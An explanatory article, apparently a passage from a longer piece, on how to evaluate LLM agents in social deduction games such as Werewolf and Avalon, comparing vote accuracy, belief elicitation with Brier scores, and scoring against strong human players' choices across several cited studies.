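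Qwen3-1.7B voted so accurately because it played the rest of the game badly. Its questions got a "yes" only 16% of the time, so the Insider usually had to say the word outright and was the only player to guess correctly in 80% of the games. One player then accused the Insider, and the others copied the accusation word for word. GPT-5-mini's players asked better questions and found the word together, so a correct guess didn't reveal who the Insider was. Vote accuracy alone would make Qwen3-1.7B look better than GPT-5-mini at working out who the Insider is.

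Models will follow a call to vote against a player even when there is no hidden team. He and colleagues also tested Survivor and Dead Last, in which players openly form alliances and vote each other out. After one player called for a vote against someone, 65% of the other players' votes went to that person, compared with 24% expected by chance. This shows how much a vote can reflect someone else's choice, though following the call may be sensible in games about alliances.

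### Votes that do not reflect beliefs

Sometimes an agent casts a strategic vote, chosen for its effect on the game and not because the agent believes the target is an opponent.

One reason is to avoid attention. When votes are public, a player who votes against the majority has to explain why, and a Seer who does so may reveal private knowledge. In Huang and Xiao's Mafia games, citizens who had voted for a mafia member were more likely to die the following night, which suggests that this caution is reasonable. Voting with the majority against an innocent player may be a strategic mistake, but it doesn't show that the Seer has misidentified the werewolves.

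When the village is about to exile a werewolf anyway, the werewolf's partner can vote for the exile to look innocent. If any vote for a werewolf is correct, this vote counts as correct even though it betrays a teammate. If a correct vote is one against the opposing team, werewolves score close to 100% because they already know who is on their team. Neither score measures deduction, so evaluators should leave werewolves out when they calculate vote accuracy.

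The votes in SocialGym don't suggest that the strongest models often vote against a fellow werewolf as a trick. GPT-5-mini never voted against its partner, and GPT-4o did so in only 3% of its votes. Qwen3-1.7B had the highest rate, 36%, but it voted so badly as a villager that confusion is a more likely explanation than strategy. Sacrificing a partner also loses half the team when there are only two werewolves.

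Even sincere, correct votes can lose the game for the village if they are split between werewolves. Suppose five players are left in a game under Game Arena's rules, two werewolves and three villagers. Both werewolves vote for the same villager. Two of the villagers vote for one werewolf, and the third votes for the other. The vote is tied at two each, so nobody leaves. That night the werewolves kill a villager and win, because the teams are now equal in number. Every villager had a vote accuracy of 100% that day. If the third villager had voted with the other two, the village would have exiled a werewolf and stayed in the game.

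Vote accuracy also doesn't measure whether a vote is well timed. A Seer who votes alone against a known werewolf on the first day is right, but may die that night before finding the second werewolf. The same vote a day later, with more evidence and allies, could win the game.

### Why the scores could not separate Game Arena's models

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated both *DSGBench* scores for the eight models that played Werewolf in Game Arena. Every model had an identification precision of around 0.65 and a voting success score close to 1.0. The models' game results differed clearly, so neither score could show which models were better.

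Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute this to conformity. They say capable models learn to agree on a target during the discussion, because disagreeing might reveal their role or something they know. The vote then mostly confirms the group's decision. They add that a model that has correctly identified an opponent may still vote for someone else to protect its cover.

Players vote one after another, so everyone except the first voter can see which way the vote is going, which makes it easy to conform. But Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did not compare the models' private conclusions with their votes, or rerun the games with simultaneous voting, so conformity remains a plausible guess. The voting success score may also be high because the critical votes were mostly those that had succeeded.

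Vote accuracy ranged from 16% to 77% in SocialGym, while identification precision hardly varied in Game Arena. One reason is probably that Game Arena tested leading models from several companies, while SocialGym included some small enough to run on a laptop. Another reason is that different models can play on the same team in Game Arena, so a weak model can copy a strong one and get the same score. In SocialGym, the villagers all use the same model, so a weak model has no stronger teammate to copy.

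### When the most suspicious player is the wrong choice

In ordinary Werewolf, a villager who finds an opponent usually wants to vote for that player. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) changes this by adding a Jester, who belongs to neither team and wins only if the other players vote them out, in which case the village and the werewolves both lose. The Jester therefore tries to look suspicious, and the other players have to work out whether a suspicious player is a werewolf or the Jester.

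Each game had ten players: six Villagers, a Doctor, two Werewolves and the Jester. Mittal removed the Seer so that the village would have no reliable source of information. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B played 20 games each, with the same model in all ten seats. In half of the games, the Jester could read lessons from its earlier games.

The Jester won 55% of the 60 games, the village 37% and the werewolves 8%. To check whether GPT-4.1 was simply bad at Werewolf, Mittal replaced the Jester with another Villager. The village then won all 11 games, compared with 35% of similar games with a Jester.

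A villager's vote for the Jester counts as correct under the usual definition of vote accuracy, because the Jester is an opponent. But the vote also helps the village lose, because the Jester wins by being voted out. A village could vote only for opponents and still lose on the first day.

The werewolves' votes are even harder to defend. Werewolves know one another, so they know that any other suspicious player is either an innocent villager or the Jester. Their prompt also warns them not to exile someone just for looking suspicious. Yet, depending on whether the Jester could learn, werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day in 60% to 70% of games with GPT-4.1, 20% to 30% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 30% to 40% with Llama-3.3-70B. These votes cannot have been clever sacrifices, because a werewolf never gains from a Jester's win.

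The werewolves may have recognised the Jester and chosen badly, or they may not have recognised the Jester at all. Mittal had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts of 54 finished games and guess the hidden roles. It identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, about as often as if it had picked one of the four roles at random. Mittal concluded that the transcripts contain nothing that separates a Jester from a werewolf. That conclusion is too strong, because a better reader might find clues that DeepSeek-V3.1 missed. The model correctly identified 83.5% of Villagers, but a judge that answered "Villager" most of the time would also do well on them.

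The individual percentages are rough because there were ten games for each combination of model and learning condition, but the point about scoring doesn't depend on them. A player who can't tell the Jester from a werewolf can still reason that the most suspicious player may be a Jester who wants to be voted out. Vote accuracy doesn't measure how well a player decides what to do about such a suspicion.

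### The votes in the invented game

The table below scores the invented game by counting votes for a werewolf. The chance rate is the average over the votes each village player cast. E died before the first vote, so E has no score.

| Player | Role | Votes for a werewolf | Chance rate | Where the votes came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Werewolf | 0 of 2 | – | Knew both werewolves |
| B | Werewolf | 1 of 3 | – | Voted against A to look innocent |
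| C | Seer | 1 of 2 | 42% | Knew about A before either vote |
| D | Doctor | 3 of 3 | 44% | Voted for B on day 1, then had C's findings |
| F | Villager | 1 of 1 | 33% | Voted for B on day 1 |
| G | Villager | 1 of 1 | 33% | Voted for B on day 1 |
| H | Villager | 2 of 3 | 44% | Wrong on day 1, then had C's findings |

C's vote accuracy is only 50%, even though C knew from the first night that A was a werewolf. C cast the wrong vote for strategic reasons and needed no deduction to cast the right one, so the score doesn't measure how well C reasons.

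It doesn't measure C's judgement well either. If C had voted for A on day 1, G and B would have tied with three votes each, and G would have stayed in the game. But a lone vote against A might have led the werewolves to kill C that night, before C could investigate B. To decide whether C was right to hide, an evaluator needs another standard, such as what a strong human player would have done.

H scores higher than C, at 67%, although both of H's correct votes merely followed C's findings.

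B gets credit for a deceptive vote against A. Under the other definition, in which a correct vote names the voter's own opponent, B would score 2 out of 3, because the vote against A, B's cleverest, would count as wrong.

D, F and G have perfect scores, and their votes for B on day 1 are the best evidence of deduction in the game. But F was the strongest arguer in the group and may have persuaded the other two, so the votes alone don't show whether all three identified B independently or only one did.

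### When vote accuracy is still useful

Most of these problems come from counting the wrong votes or from letting players see one another's votes. An ordinary Villager has less reason than a Seer to vote insincerely, because it has no secret role or private findings to protect. Simultaneous voting stops players from copying earlier votes, and secret voting stops them from gaining cover by siding with the majority. *DSGBench*, for example, tells each agent that the other players will not see its vote. A Villager who regularly beats the chance rate under such conditions is getting useful information from somewhere.

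Secret voting doesn't stop players from following a persuasive speaker. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving every model the same recorded discussion, as in the test on 300 human games. The arguments and the liars are then the same for every model, so differences in votes are more likely to come from the models.

Lower vote accuracy can also be a sign of worse play, even when players vote inaccurately on purpose. He et al. had GPT-5-mini write itself a guide to Werewolf from the rules alone. The guide recommended "probe votes", in which a player votes for someone to see who defends them. When village players used the guide, the share of their votes that went to werewolves fell from 68% to 48%, and their win rate fell from 63% to 40% over 60 games. The guide contained other advice too, so the probe votes may not fully explain these drops. But the village should have won more often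 if the less accurate votes had given it valuable information.

Even an honest, secret vote records only a player's first choice. A Villager who is almost certain that a player is a werewolf may cast the same vote as one who can barely choose between two suspects. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to ask each of them privately what they believe.

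## How can what an agent believes be separated from how it votes?

In belief elicitation, an evaluator privately asks an agent how likely each player is to hold each role, and later compares the answers with the true roles. The answers have no effect on the game, so most of the reasons for voting strategically don't apply to them.

### How to ask

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with transcripts of eight-player Werewolf games from Game Arena. They asked nine models about 500 positions. The procedure has four steps:

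1. Freeze a game at some point, for instance just before a player speaks or votes.
2. Choose a player and collect only what that player could know at that point: their own role, their private findings, and all public messages, votes and deaths.
3. Show this to the model and ask for the probability, from 0 to 1, that a named player is a werewolf.
4. Score the answer against the true role.

Smolin and Wilder asked about one player per position, but an evaluator can repeat the third step for every living player. In one of their positions, the model takes the role of Alex, a Doctor, on the first day. One Villager is dead, only Charlie has spoken, and the model must estimate the probability that Jamie is a werewolf. Two of the other six players are werewolves and Jamie has not spoken, so a sensible answer is about one in three. The prompt includes a warning that the question may not be about the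 model's next move, which discourages strategic answers.

### How to score the answers

Suppose an evaluator freezes the invented game just before the vote on day 1 and puts two models, X and Y, in F's seat. They give these probabilities that each player is a werewolf:

| Player | True role | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Werewolf | 60% | 25% |
| B | Werewolf | 90% | 40% |
| C | Seer | 10% | 35% |
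| D | Doctor | 10% | 30% |
| G | Villager | 10% | 35% |
| H | Villager | 20% | 35% |

Each column adds up to 200% because there are two werewolves. Both models give B the highest probability of being a werewolf and would probably vote for B, so vote accuracy could not distinguish between them. Three other scores are common.

The **top-1 hit rate** is the share of positions in which the agent's top suspect is a werewolf. Both models get this position right. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

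The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a werewolf and 0 for anyone else. Lower is better. For model X it is

(0.40² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.20²) ÷ 6 = 0.04.

Model Y's beliefs score 0.23, even though its main suspect is a werewolf. This is slightly worse than the 0.22 that a player who knew nothing would score by giving everyone a probability of one in three.

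**Separability** is the average probability given to werewolves minus the average given to everyone else. It is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625 for X and about −0.01 for Y, which on average suspects innocent players slightly more than werewolves.

The Brier score also rewards honesty, since an agent that thinks a player is 70% likely to be a werewolf gets its best expected score by answering 70%. It penalizes exaggeration, as a probability of 95% on an innocent player adds 0.90 to the sum of squares. This matters because models are often overconfident. When LLM observers in Mittal's games flagged deception with a stated confidence of 0.5 to 0.7, they were right only about 24% to 39% of the time. Their more confident flags were right more often, so the ratings were still informative.

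### Giving agents beliefs from outside

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* takes its belief probabilities from a separate program, not from the language model. The program keeps a table of how likely each player is to hold each role and updates it by fixed rules after every claim, vote or death. The researchers can hide the table from the agents and use it only for analysis, or put a summary of it in the agents' prompts.

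The program works with log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. Each event changes the log-odds by

weight of the evidence × direction of the evidence × credibility of the source.

If a player is 38% likely to be a werewolf, a claim worth +1 raises this to about 62%. The same claim from a speaker who is half as credible raises it only to about 50%. The researchers set the weights by hand, so players rated at 62% may not be werewolves 62% of the time.

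The experiment consisted of 1,080 nine-player games, all using one DeepSeek model. Each game had three werewolves, a Seer, a Witch, three Villagers and a Hunter, who can sometimes shoot another player when dying. The main comparison used 200 pairs of games. Both games in a pair had the same random seed, but all agents saw the belief summary in one and none saw it in the other. The village won 39.0% of the games with the summary and 20.5% of those without it. In 58 pairs the village won only with the summary, and in 21 it won only without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

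In two further sets of games, only one team received the summary:

| Who saw the beliefs | Games | Village win rate | Top-1 hit rate | Separability | Actions matching the top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | – | – | – |
| Both teams | 200 | 39.0% | 68.6% | 0.36 | 21% |
| Village only | 150 | 25.3% | 49.3% | 0.04 | 37% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 89.9% | 0.80 | 9% |

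The hit rate of 68.6% overstates what the program could work out from the evidence, because it includes the tables kept for werewolves, who know their partners from the start. The Brier score of 0.160 for the games in which both teams saw the beliefs has the same flaw. The village-only games are a better guide. In those games, the program's top suspect was a werewolf 49.3% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a random guess among the other eight players, and its separability was close to zero.

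The win rates are harder to explain, because the village won more often when only the werewolves saw the summary than when only the villagers did. If the summary helped by making villagers better detectives, the village should gain most when only villagers see it. The gap is six points, which could easily be chance with 150 games in each condition. But the village also won much less often when only villagers saw the summary than when everyone did, and that difference is harder to attribute to chance.

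The paper does not establish why the village won more often when agents were given a belief summary. The extra text may have changed how the werewolves behaved, regardless of its content. A good test would be to give agents a summary with the probabilities shuffled among the players. If the village still won more often, the information in the summary could not be the reason. The researchers have not yet run this test. Their games without beliefs also used a prompt designed around a belief summary, with the summary removed, which may have made those agents play worse than they would have with a prompt written for games without beliefs.

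The change in the Witch's behaviour is easier to trace. Without beliefs, the Witch tried to poison someone in 29 of the 200 games and hit a member of the village 22 times. With beliefs, it tried 11 times and hit a member of the village four times. It poisoned seven werewolves in both cases, so it seems mainly to have become more cautious.

### When an agent acts against a belief

In the games where both teams saw the summary, only 21% of the relevant actions targeted the program's top suspect. This figure combines both teams, and a werewolf who followed the list would often attack a partner, which probably explains why the rate was only 9% when werewolves alone saw it. The 37% rate when only the village saw it is a better measure of whether agents used the summary, but it still counts only exact matches, so an agent that used the list to rule out two suspects and then chose a third would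 count as ignoring it.

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* distinguishes three kinds of deviation from a belief:

- A **harmful deviation** ignores a useful belief and hurts the agent's team, as when a Villager votes away from a strong suspect for no clear reason.
- A **justified override** departs from a weak or incomplete belief because the agent has noticed something better, such as a contradiction in what a player said.
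- A **strategic deviation** goes against the belief for its effect on the game, as a strategic vote does.

The paper did not sort its deviations into these kinds on a large scale, and doing so would be difficult. In the invented game, C's vote for G on day 1 is a strategic deviation because of C's motive, but someone who looked only at the result might call it harmful. To classify the vote, an evaluator would need to know why C cast it and what would probably have happened if C had voted differently.

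Because the beliefs come from a separate program and nobody asked the DeepSeek agents for their own, a deviation may also mean only that an agent's beliefs differed from the program's.

The researchers also tried telling agents more forcefully to follow the top suspect. Over 80 games per version, the share of actions that matched the top suspect rose only from 25% to 28%. The village's win rate fell from 41% to 36%, a difference that may be due to chance. Agents gain little from following the list when the top suspect is barely more suspicious than the next one.

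### How an accusation changes a belief

Evaluators can also measure how beliefs change. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* does this by questioning models about 200 finished seven-player games between LLM agents. Because the games are over, the questions cannot affect play, and every model reads the same messages.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 mark every message in which one player suspected or accused another, 1,224 in all. Its labels matched those of human checkers in 144 of 150 cases. For each message, the researchers picked one or two surviving village players at random and showed the tested model the game from each player's position. The model rated both the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly werewolf). It then read the message and reported how far each rating had shifted, again from −3 to +3.

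The study covered 40 configurations of open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Before reading the message, the smallest models rated true werewolves 0.80 points higher than true villagers, and models above 10 billion parameters rated them about 1.3 points higher. In a smaller follow-up, the gap was 2.01 points for six leading closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

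Direct accusations made the open models more suspicious of the accused, even when the accuser was lying. Suspicion rose by 0.98 points on average when the accuser belonged to the village, and by 0.74 when the accuser was a werewolf. Direct accusations also made the accuser look more innocent. Milder expressions of suspicion also raised suspicion of the accused, but by less.

The effect of a werewolf's accusation depended largely on whether the model already trusted the accuser. The table shows how much more suspicious models became of a player after a werewolf had suspected or accused that player. A negative number means that models became less suspicious.

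| Model size (parameters) | Accuser trusted | Neutral | Accuser distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 5–9 billion | 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 10–29 billion | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 30 billion or more | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| Six leading closed models | 0.81 | 0.05 | −0.62 |

The leading models treat an accusation from a suspected werewolf as evidence that the accused is innocent, which is usually sound reasoning. Small models still shift towards the accusation. But every group shifts towards an accusation from a player it trusts, and across the 40 open configurations the average shift was almost the same whether that accuser was a villager (0.94) or a werewolf (0.96).

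The paper presents this as a failure to consider that a trusted accuser may be mistaken or lying. That is a little harsh, because a model that has already mistaken a werewolf for a villager has good reason to listen to that player, and the error may lie in the earlier judgement. An evaluator could not tell misplaced trust from a poor response to the accusation by looking only at the vote, but can examine both by using the ratings from before and after the message.

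Seeing its first rating may anchor the model's answer when it reports the shift. Asking for two independent ratings would avoid this, but the model might then reassess the whole game, so the difference between the ratings would no longer reflect the accusation alone.

### What could anyone have inferred?

A belief can be wrong because the agent reasoned badly or because the evidence was poor. To tell these apart, an evaluator can calculate the probability of each role from the evidence and compare the agent's belief with the result.

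*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple puzzle based on Avalon. Two of five players are evil. A mission by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. There are ten possible pairs of evil players, but only four of them put one evil player on each mission. Eve is in none of those four pairs, so she must be good, and each of the others has a 50% chance of being evil. Two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed to work out that Eve was good.

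Xu, Meng and colleagues, in *CSP4SDG*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. An LLM first translates the record of a game into a list of constraints, and a program then does the calculation:

1. It lists every possible assignment of roles to players.
2. It deletes the assignments that contradict established facts, such as a revealed role or a failed mission.
3. It gives each remaining assignment a score, which is higher the better the assignment fits what the players said and how they voted. An explicit claim counts for a great deal and a vague suspicion for little.
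4. It divides each score by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose somebody in the puzzle says they vaguely suspect Alice, and the program gives this a weight of 0.2. The two assignments in which Alice is evil now score 1.2 each, and the other two still score 1. The probability that Alice is evil rises from 50% to 2.4 ÷ 4.4, or about 55%.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to recorded games between people and measured the average probability it gave to each player's true role. In Avalon games in which no good player lied about their role, the method scored 0.34 using only public evidence, compared with 0.27 for random guessing. In similar games of Mafia, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.68. These averages include the early rounds, when players have little evidence, but they suggest that the public record often supports only weak conclusions. In Avalon, the method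 scored 0.65 from the position of Merlin, who knows which players are evil.

An agent should therefore not lose marks for being unsure when the calculated probabilities also leave the answer uncertain. On day 1 of the invented game, the established facts gave H no reason to suspect one player more than another, so for H each of the other six had a one-in-three chance of being a werewolf. Whether H's vote for G was bad reasoning or bad luck depends entirely on what the players had said that day.

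Xu and colleagues' program is a less reliable benchmark where it relies on what players say. It gives explicit claims a large weight, so a convincing liar can skew its results, and it discards tone and wording that a good player might notice. An agent can therefore legitimately outperform it. Only the second step, which removes impossible role assignments, sets a standard that every agent should meet.

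Xu and colleagues tested five LLMs, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on the public evidence from Avalon. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.16, well below random guessing. All five are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a model's stated probabilities can be worse than chance.

### Do stated beliefs predict votes?

Asking a model what it believes is useful only if its answers are related to its actions. Smolin and Wilder tested this by asking each model 16 questions about the same position. Three asked how likely a player was to be a werewolf, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet on that player's role. They checked how well the answers to one kind of question predicted the answers to the other.

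On a measure where random predictions score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1, the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 across Werewolf and two unrelated subjects, medical screening and forecasting the results of experiments. Weaker models scored much lower. For the best models, a single stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

One of the decisions was a hypothetical vote. Smolin and Wilder told the model to imagine the final daytime vote, where it only had to decide whether to eliminate one player. This removes most reasons to vote strategically, and there are no earlier votes to copy. So the result shows that strong models vote in line with their stated beliefs when they have little reason not to. If such a model votes against its stated beliefs in a real game, strategy or pressure from the other players becomes a more likely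 explanation than that the beliefs it gave the evaluator were meaningless.

Other studies have found gaps between the beliefs models state and how they act. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for diagnoses and found that their decisions contained information about the patient that their stated probabilities left out, though only slightly for the strongest models. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but did not act more carefully when mistakes were penalized very heavily. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), older models playing human characters in a game about trust did not behave as they had predicted. None of the three studies used social deduction games, but they are a good reason to check the link between beliefs and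 actions for each model before relying on it.

A single answer can also be unrepresentative. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same position several times and then state a probability. About half the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. A fresh copy of a model may therefore hold a different belief from the copy that played the game. Evaluators can ask several times and average the answers, or include the agent's reasoning from the game in the question.

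### Asking without changing the game

Asking an agent during play is riskier, because the question may change what it does next. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), researchers had a model predict the other player's next move before choosing its own. According to *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), this improved coordination in some of the games. Similarly, evaluations such as *WereWolf-Plus*, in which agents guess the other players' identities before they vote, may make an agent more likely to vote for the player it just named as its main suspect.

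With a language model, an evaluator can simply copy the agent's prompt, ask the copy what it believes, and keep the answer out of the real agent's prompt. Yamin and colleagues used this kind of separation when they asked for beliefs and actions in different conversations. Human players can't be tested this way because they remember the question.

### Good beliefs and poor play

Perfect beliefs alone would not make an agent a good player. Rahimirad and colleagues built an Avalon agent called GRAIL, which plays only on the good team. A program outside the LLM estimates who is evil, and GRAIL approves a mission only if it rates every member as more likely good than evil. Its votes therefore follow its beliefs by design.

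Four GRAIL agents won 68% of 40 games against two kinds of evil opponent. Four agents of an older design, ReCon, won 20%. When one GRAIL agent replaced one of the four ReCon agents, the team won 23%, only one more game. Rahimirad and colleagues report that GRAIL often fails to explain its reasoning persuasively, and one well-informed player who cannot convince the others has little influence on a group vote.

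Choosing when to speak is a separate skill too. In the invented game, C would get excellent belief elicitation scores on both days, but neither those scores nor vote accuracy would show whether C was right to hide on day 1. Song and colleagues also test how well models infer opponents' roles, but as a separate task from voting, and they judge the vote against what a strong human player did in the same position.

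## Can agents be scored against the choices of strong human players?

Reference-based evaluation scores an agent by comparing its choices with those of a strong human player in the same position. Song and colleagues built a test of this kind from WereBench, a collection of Werewolf games between people, and WereAlign, a set of tasks for scoring models against what happened in those games.

### From a television show to an answer key

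WereBench covers more than 80 games from *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf show, with over 100 hours of video, 48 players, 30 roles and 15 rule variants. Song and colleagues preferred the show to recordings of online games, where players chat idly, lose their connection or make random moves. The show also has an expert host who explains the players' bluffs and motives after each game.

Annotators identified who was speaking and reconstructed every vote, death and use of a special power. Two annotators redid a tenth of this work and agreed almost perfectly. Annotators then marked decisive moments involving a game's most valuable player (MVP).

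WereAlign's speech questions start from these moments. The model reads the rules, the public events and the speeches up to that point, and then chooses one of nine options. The questions cover five abilities, but the instructions for writing them don't always match the way Song and colleagues describe those abilities:

| Ability | What it should test | What the instructions treat as the right answer |
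|---|---|---|
| Role inference | Working out players' identities and intentions | A player's true role |
| Strategic judgment | Choosing the best action for the team | What the player actually did next |
| Deception reasoning | Spotting lies, or disguising oneself well | A logical error or false statement in a speech |
| Persuasive statements | Producing statements that suit the situation | The motive behind somebody's remark |
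| Counterfactual trade-off | Weighing the benefits and risks of actions | What an action actually led to |

Song and colleagues say that the right answer comes from what the MVP chose to do. Annotators read what the MVP said and did next, then describe it as a general action so that the answer option doesn't quote the speech. According to the instructions, only strategic judgment clearly works this way. The persuasion score mostly measures how well a model reads other people's motives, which is a different skill from persuading them.

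The wrong options have to look tempting, so Song and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro produce them in two ways. In the first, the model changed the situation and found the best move in the changed version. It might swap the roles of one or two players, hide an important clue, or work out what would be best for the other team. In the second, it kept the situation the same but reasoned with a bias, for instance by trusting a player who had been friendly. People then checked the results.

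### A question from the test

Song and colleagues give an example of a strategic judgment question from a game with nine players left, three of them werewolves. In this variant, a werewolf can "self-bomb" by revealing itself, which removes it from the game and immediately ends the day. Player 5 has already done so. Players 4 and 10 both claim to be the Seer, and player 10 says that player 7 is a werewolf. Player 7 claims to be the Guard, a role that protects others.

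Player 7 then gives a strange speech, arguing that if player 7 were the werewolf who can kill twice, player 4 could self-bomb today and the werewolves would already have won. Player 7 takes the fact that this hasn't happened as proof of being the real Guard, and urges the others to vote out player 10. As if daring the werewolves, player 7 adds that one of them should self-bomb, kill player 11, have another self-bomb tomorrow and "leave the rest to me".

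The question is which strategy best unifies the story told by player 7's pack. These are four of the nine options:

- **A:** Quietly tell player 4 to self-bomb, and point out players 10 and 11 as the special roles to kill.
- **B:** Demand that player 4 self-bomb, and use player 5's earlier exit to turn suspicion on player 10.
- **F:** Put the votes on player 1 to calm things down for a day.
- **I:** Split the votes between players 7 and 10 and decide late.

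The answer is A. Player 7 really is a werewolf and can kill twice a night once the other werewolves are gone. The dare was an instruction to the two remaining partners. Player 4 leaves now, the last partner kills someone that night and self-bombs the next day, and player 7 then kills two more. With only two special roles left, three kills would very probably win the game.

A score based on votes would not capture this manoeuvre. But the model is given the speech containing the hidden instruction, so the question tests whether it can decode someone else's plan. It would be harder for the model to invent the plan and hide it in a speech.

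### Votes and suspects

WereAlign also has two decision tasks, which use positions that the winning team's MVP faced. In vote alignment, the model says whom it would vote to eliminate and scores only if the MVP voted for the same player. In opponent-role inference, it names the players it believes are on the other team, and Song and colleagues compare its list with the true roles. The second task resembles belief elicitation, but the model gives no probabilities.

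Song and colleagues tested 15 models, and the table shows eight of them. All scores range from 0 to 1, and the speech score is the average of the scores for the five abilities.

| Model | Speech | Vote alignment | Opponent-role inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.720 | 0.733 | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.614 | 0.642 | 0.434 |
| GPT-5 | 0.603 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.602 | 0.782 | 0.580 |
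| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.576 | 0.485 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.488 | 0.552 | 0.575 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.358 | 0.255 | 0.264 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.317 | 0.364 | 0.496 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since superseded them. For example, two Gemini 3 models led the 2026 Werewolf ranking by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues. The older results still help show how the three scores relate.

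Different models came first at matching the MVPs' votes and at identifying opponents. DeepSeek-R1 matched 64% of the MVPs' votes but scored only 0.434 at identifying opponents, below the much weaker GPT-5-nano. One possible reason is that a vote needs only one target, whom earlier speakers may have singled out, while a list of opponents must also include players nobody is discussing.

Song and colleagues single out deception and counterfactual questions as the models' main weaknesses, but role inference was just as hard on average. Across all 15 models, the mean scores were 0.44 for role inference, 0.45 for counterfactuals, 0.46 for deception, 0.59 for strategic judgment and 0.62 for persuasion.

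The vote task appears to have included only 33 votes, because all 15 vote alignment scores are multiples of 1/165 after rounding, as they would be if each model answered 33 questions five times. In that case, Gemini-2.5-Pro's lead over GPT-5 is about four votes, and each score has a margin of error of roughly 16 points. Song and colleagues report much smaller standard deviations, but these measure only how much a model's score changed when it answered the same questions again.

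### What counts as a low score?

GPT-5-nano's speech score of 0.317 is nearly three times the 0.11 expected from random guessing among nine options, although Song and colleagues describe it as close to random. A player who could rule out six options and guessed among the other three would score about the same.

That doesn't prove GPT-5-nano understood the games. Some wrong options may be easy to reject without knowing what happened, for instance because they are vaguer than the rest. An evaluator could test this by giving a model the questions and options without the transcript. If it still scored around 0.3, Song and colleagues would be broadly right that the score is close to the floor.

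The decision scores also need a chance baseline, like the one He and colleagues gave beside each model's vote accuracy. Vote alignment is a much stricter measure than vote accuracy. In a game with 12 players and four werewolves, a village player who votes at random on the first day hits a werewolf 36% of the time but matches one particular player's vote only 9% of the time. A vote alignment of 0.733 is therefore much further above chance than a vote accuracy of 73%.

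### Confusing rules and persuasive speeches

A model may choose badly because it has misunderstood an unusual rule or because another player has talked it into a mistake. Song and colleagues tried to separate these causes with two changes to the prompt. One added a relevant sentence or two from the rulebook. The other replaced the players' speeches with neutral summaries that kept the claims but removed commands such as "vote out player 10".

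The rule reminder raised GPT-5-nano's speech score from 0.317 to 0.335 and made less difference to stronger models. With the neutral summaries, DeepSeek-R1's average on the two decision tasks rose from 0.538 to 0.567, but its speech score fell from 0.614 to 0.580. Gemini-2.5-Flash's decision average also rose, from 0.496 to 0.529, and its speech score fell from 0.576 to 0.549.

This makes sense if persuasive wording misleads models when they vote but also carries clues to the speaker's motives, the subject of many speech questions. The changes are small, however, and a three-point gain on the decision average could come from a couple of votes. Song and colleagues had each model answer only one version of each question, to avoid memory effects. Nothing carries over between a language model's separate conversations, so they could have given each model every version and compared the versions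 more precisely.

### Is the winner's choice the right choice?

Song and colleagues wanted to avoid judging players by their teams' results, but they take their decision positions from MVPs on winning teams. The reference therefore excludes players who made excellent choices and lost, and may include some who gambled and got lucky.

Suppose the host of the invented game names C as the MVP. The table scores the votes a model might cast in C's seat.

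| Day | Model's vote | Votes for a werewolf? | Matches C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | No | Yes |
| 1 | A or B | Yes | No |
| 2 | A | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | B | Yes | No |

Vote alignment gives full credit for C's strategic vote on day 1, which vote accuracy counts as a mistake. But vote alignment also gives no credit to a model that votes for a werewolf that day, even though exiling A or B would have helped the village greatly.

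Now suppose D votes for H on day 3, so B wins the game. The MVP would then be a werewolf, probably B, and C's votes on the first two days would no longer be in the answer key, even though C would have made the same choices with the same information.

Song and colleagues could reasonably reply that the most valuable players on winning teams probably choose better than most, and that luck partly evens out over many games. However, they also selected matches for entertainment value, and an entertaining gamble isn't always a sound one. Evaluators could ask several experts to judge each choice without telling them who won, so that the game's result doesn't affect the standard at all.

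The same panel would also help when several votes are equally good. On day 2, C has revealed that both A and B are werewolves. A model that votes for B has understood the situation correctly, but it scores the same as one that votes for D. Requiring the exact target is defensible, because a village that splits its votes can lose, and Song and colleagues want to measure whether the model joins the winning coalition. But when C casts the first vote, there is no coalition to join yet. If six of ten experts would vote for A and four for B, a fairer score would give substantial credit for either.

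The speech questions reduce this problem by listing the alternatives, so the right answer only has to be better than eight others. But in the example about player 7, options A and B both have player 4 self-bomb, and the choice between them depends on small details of the plan.

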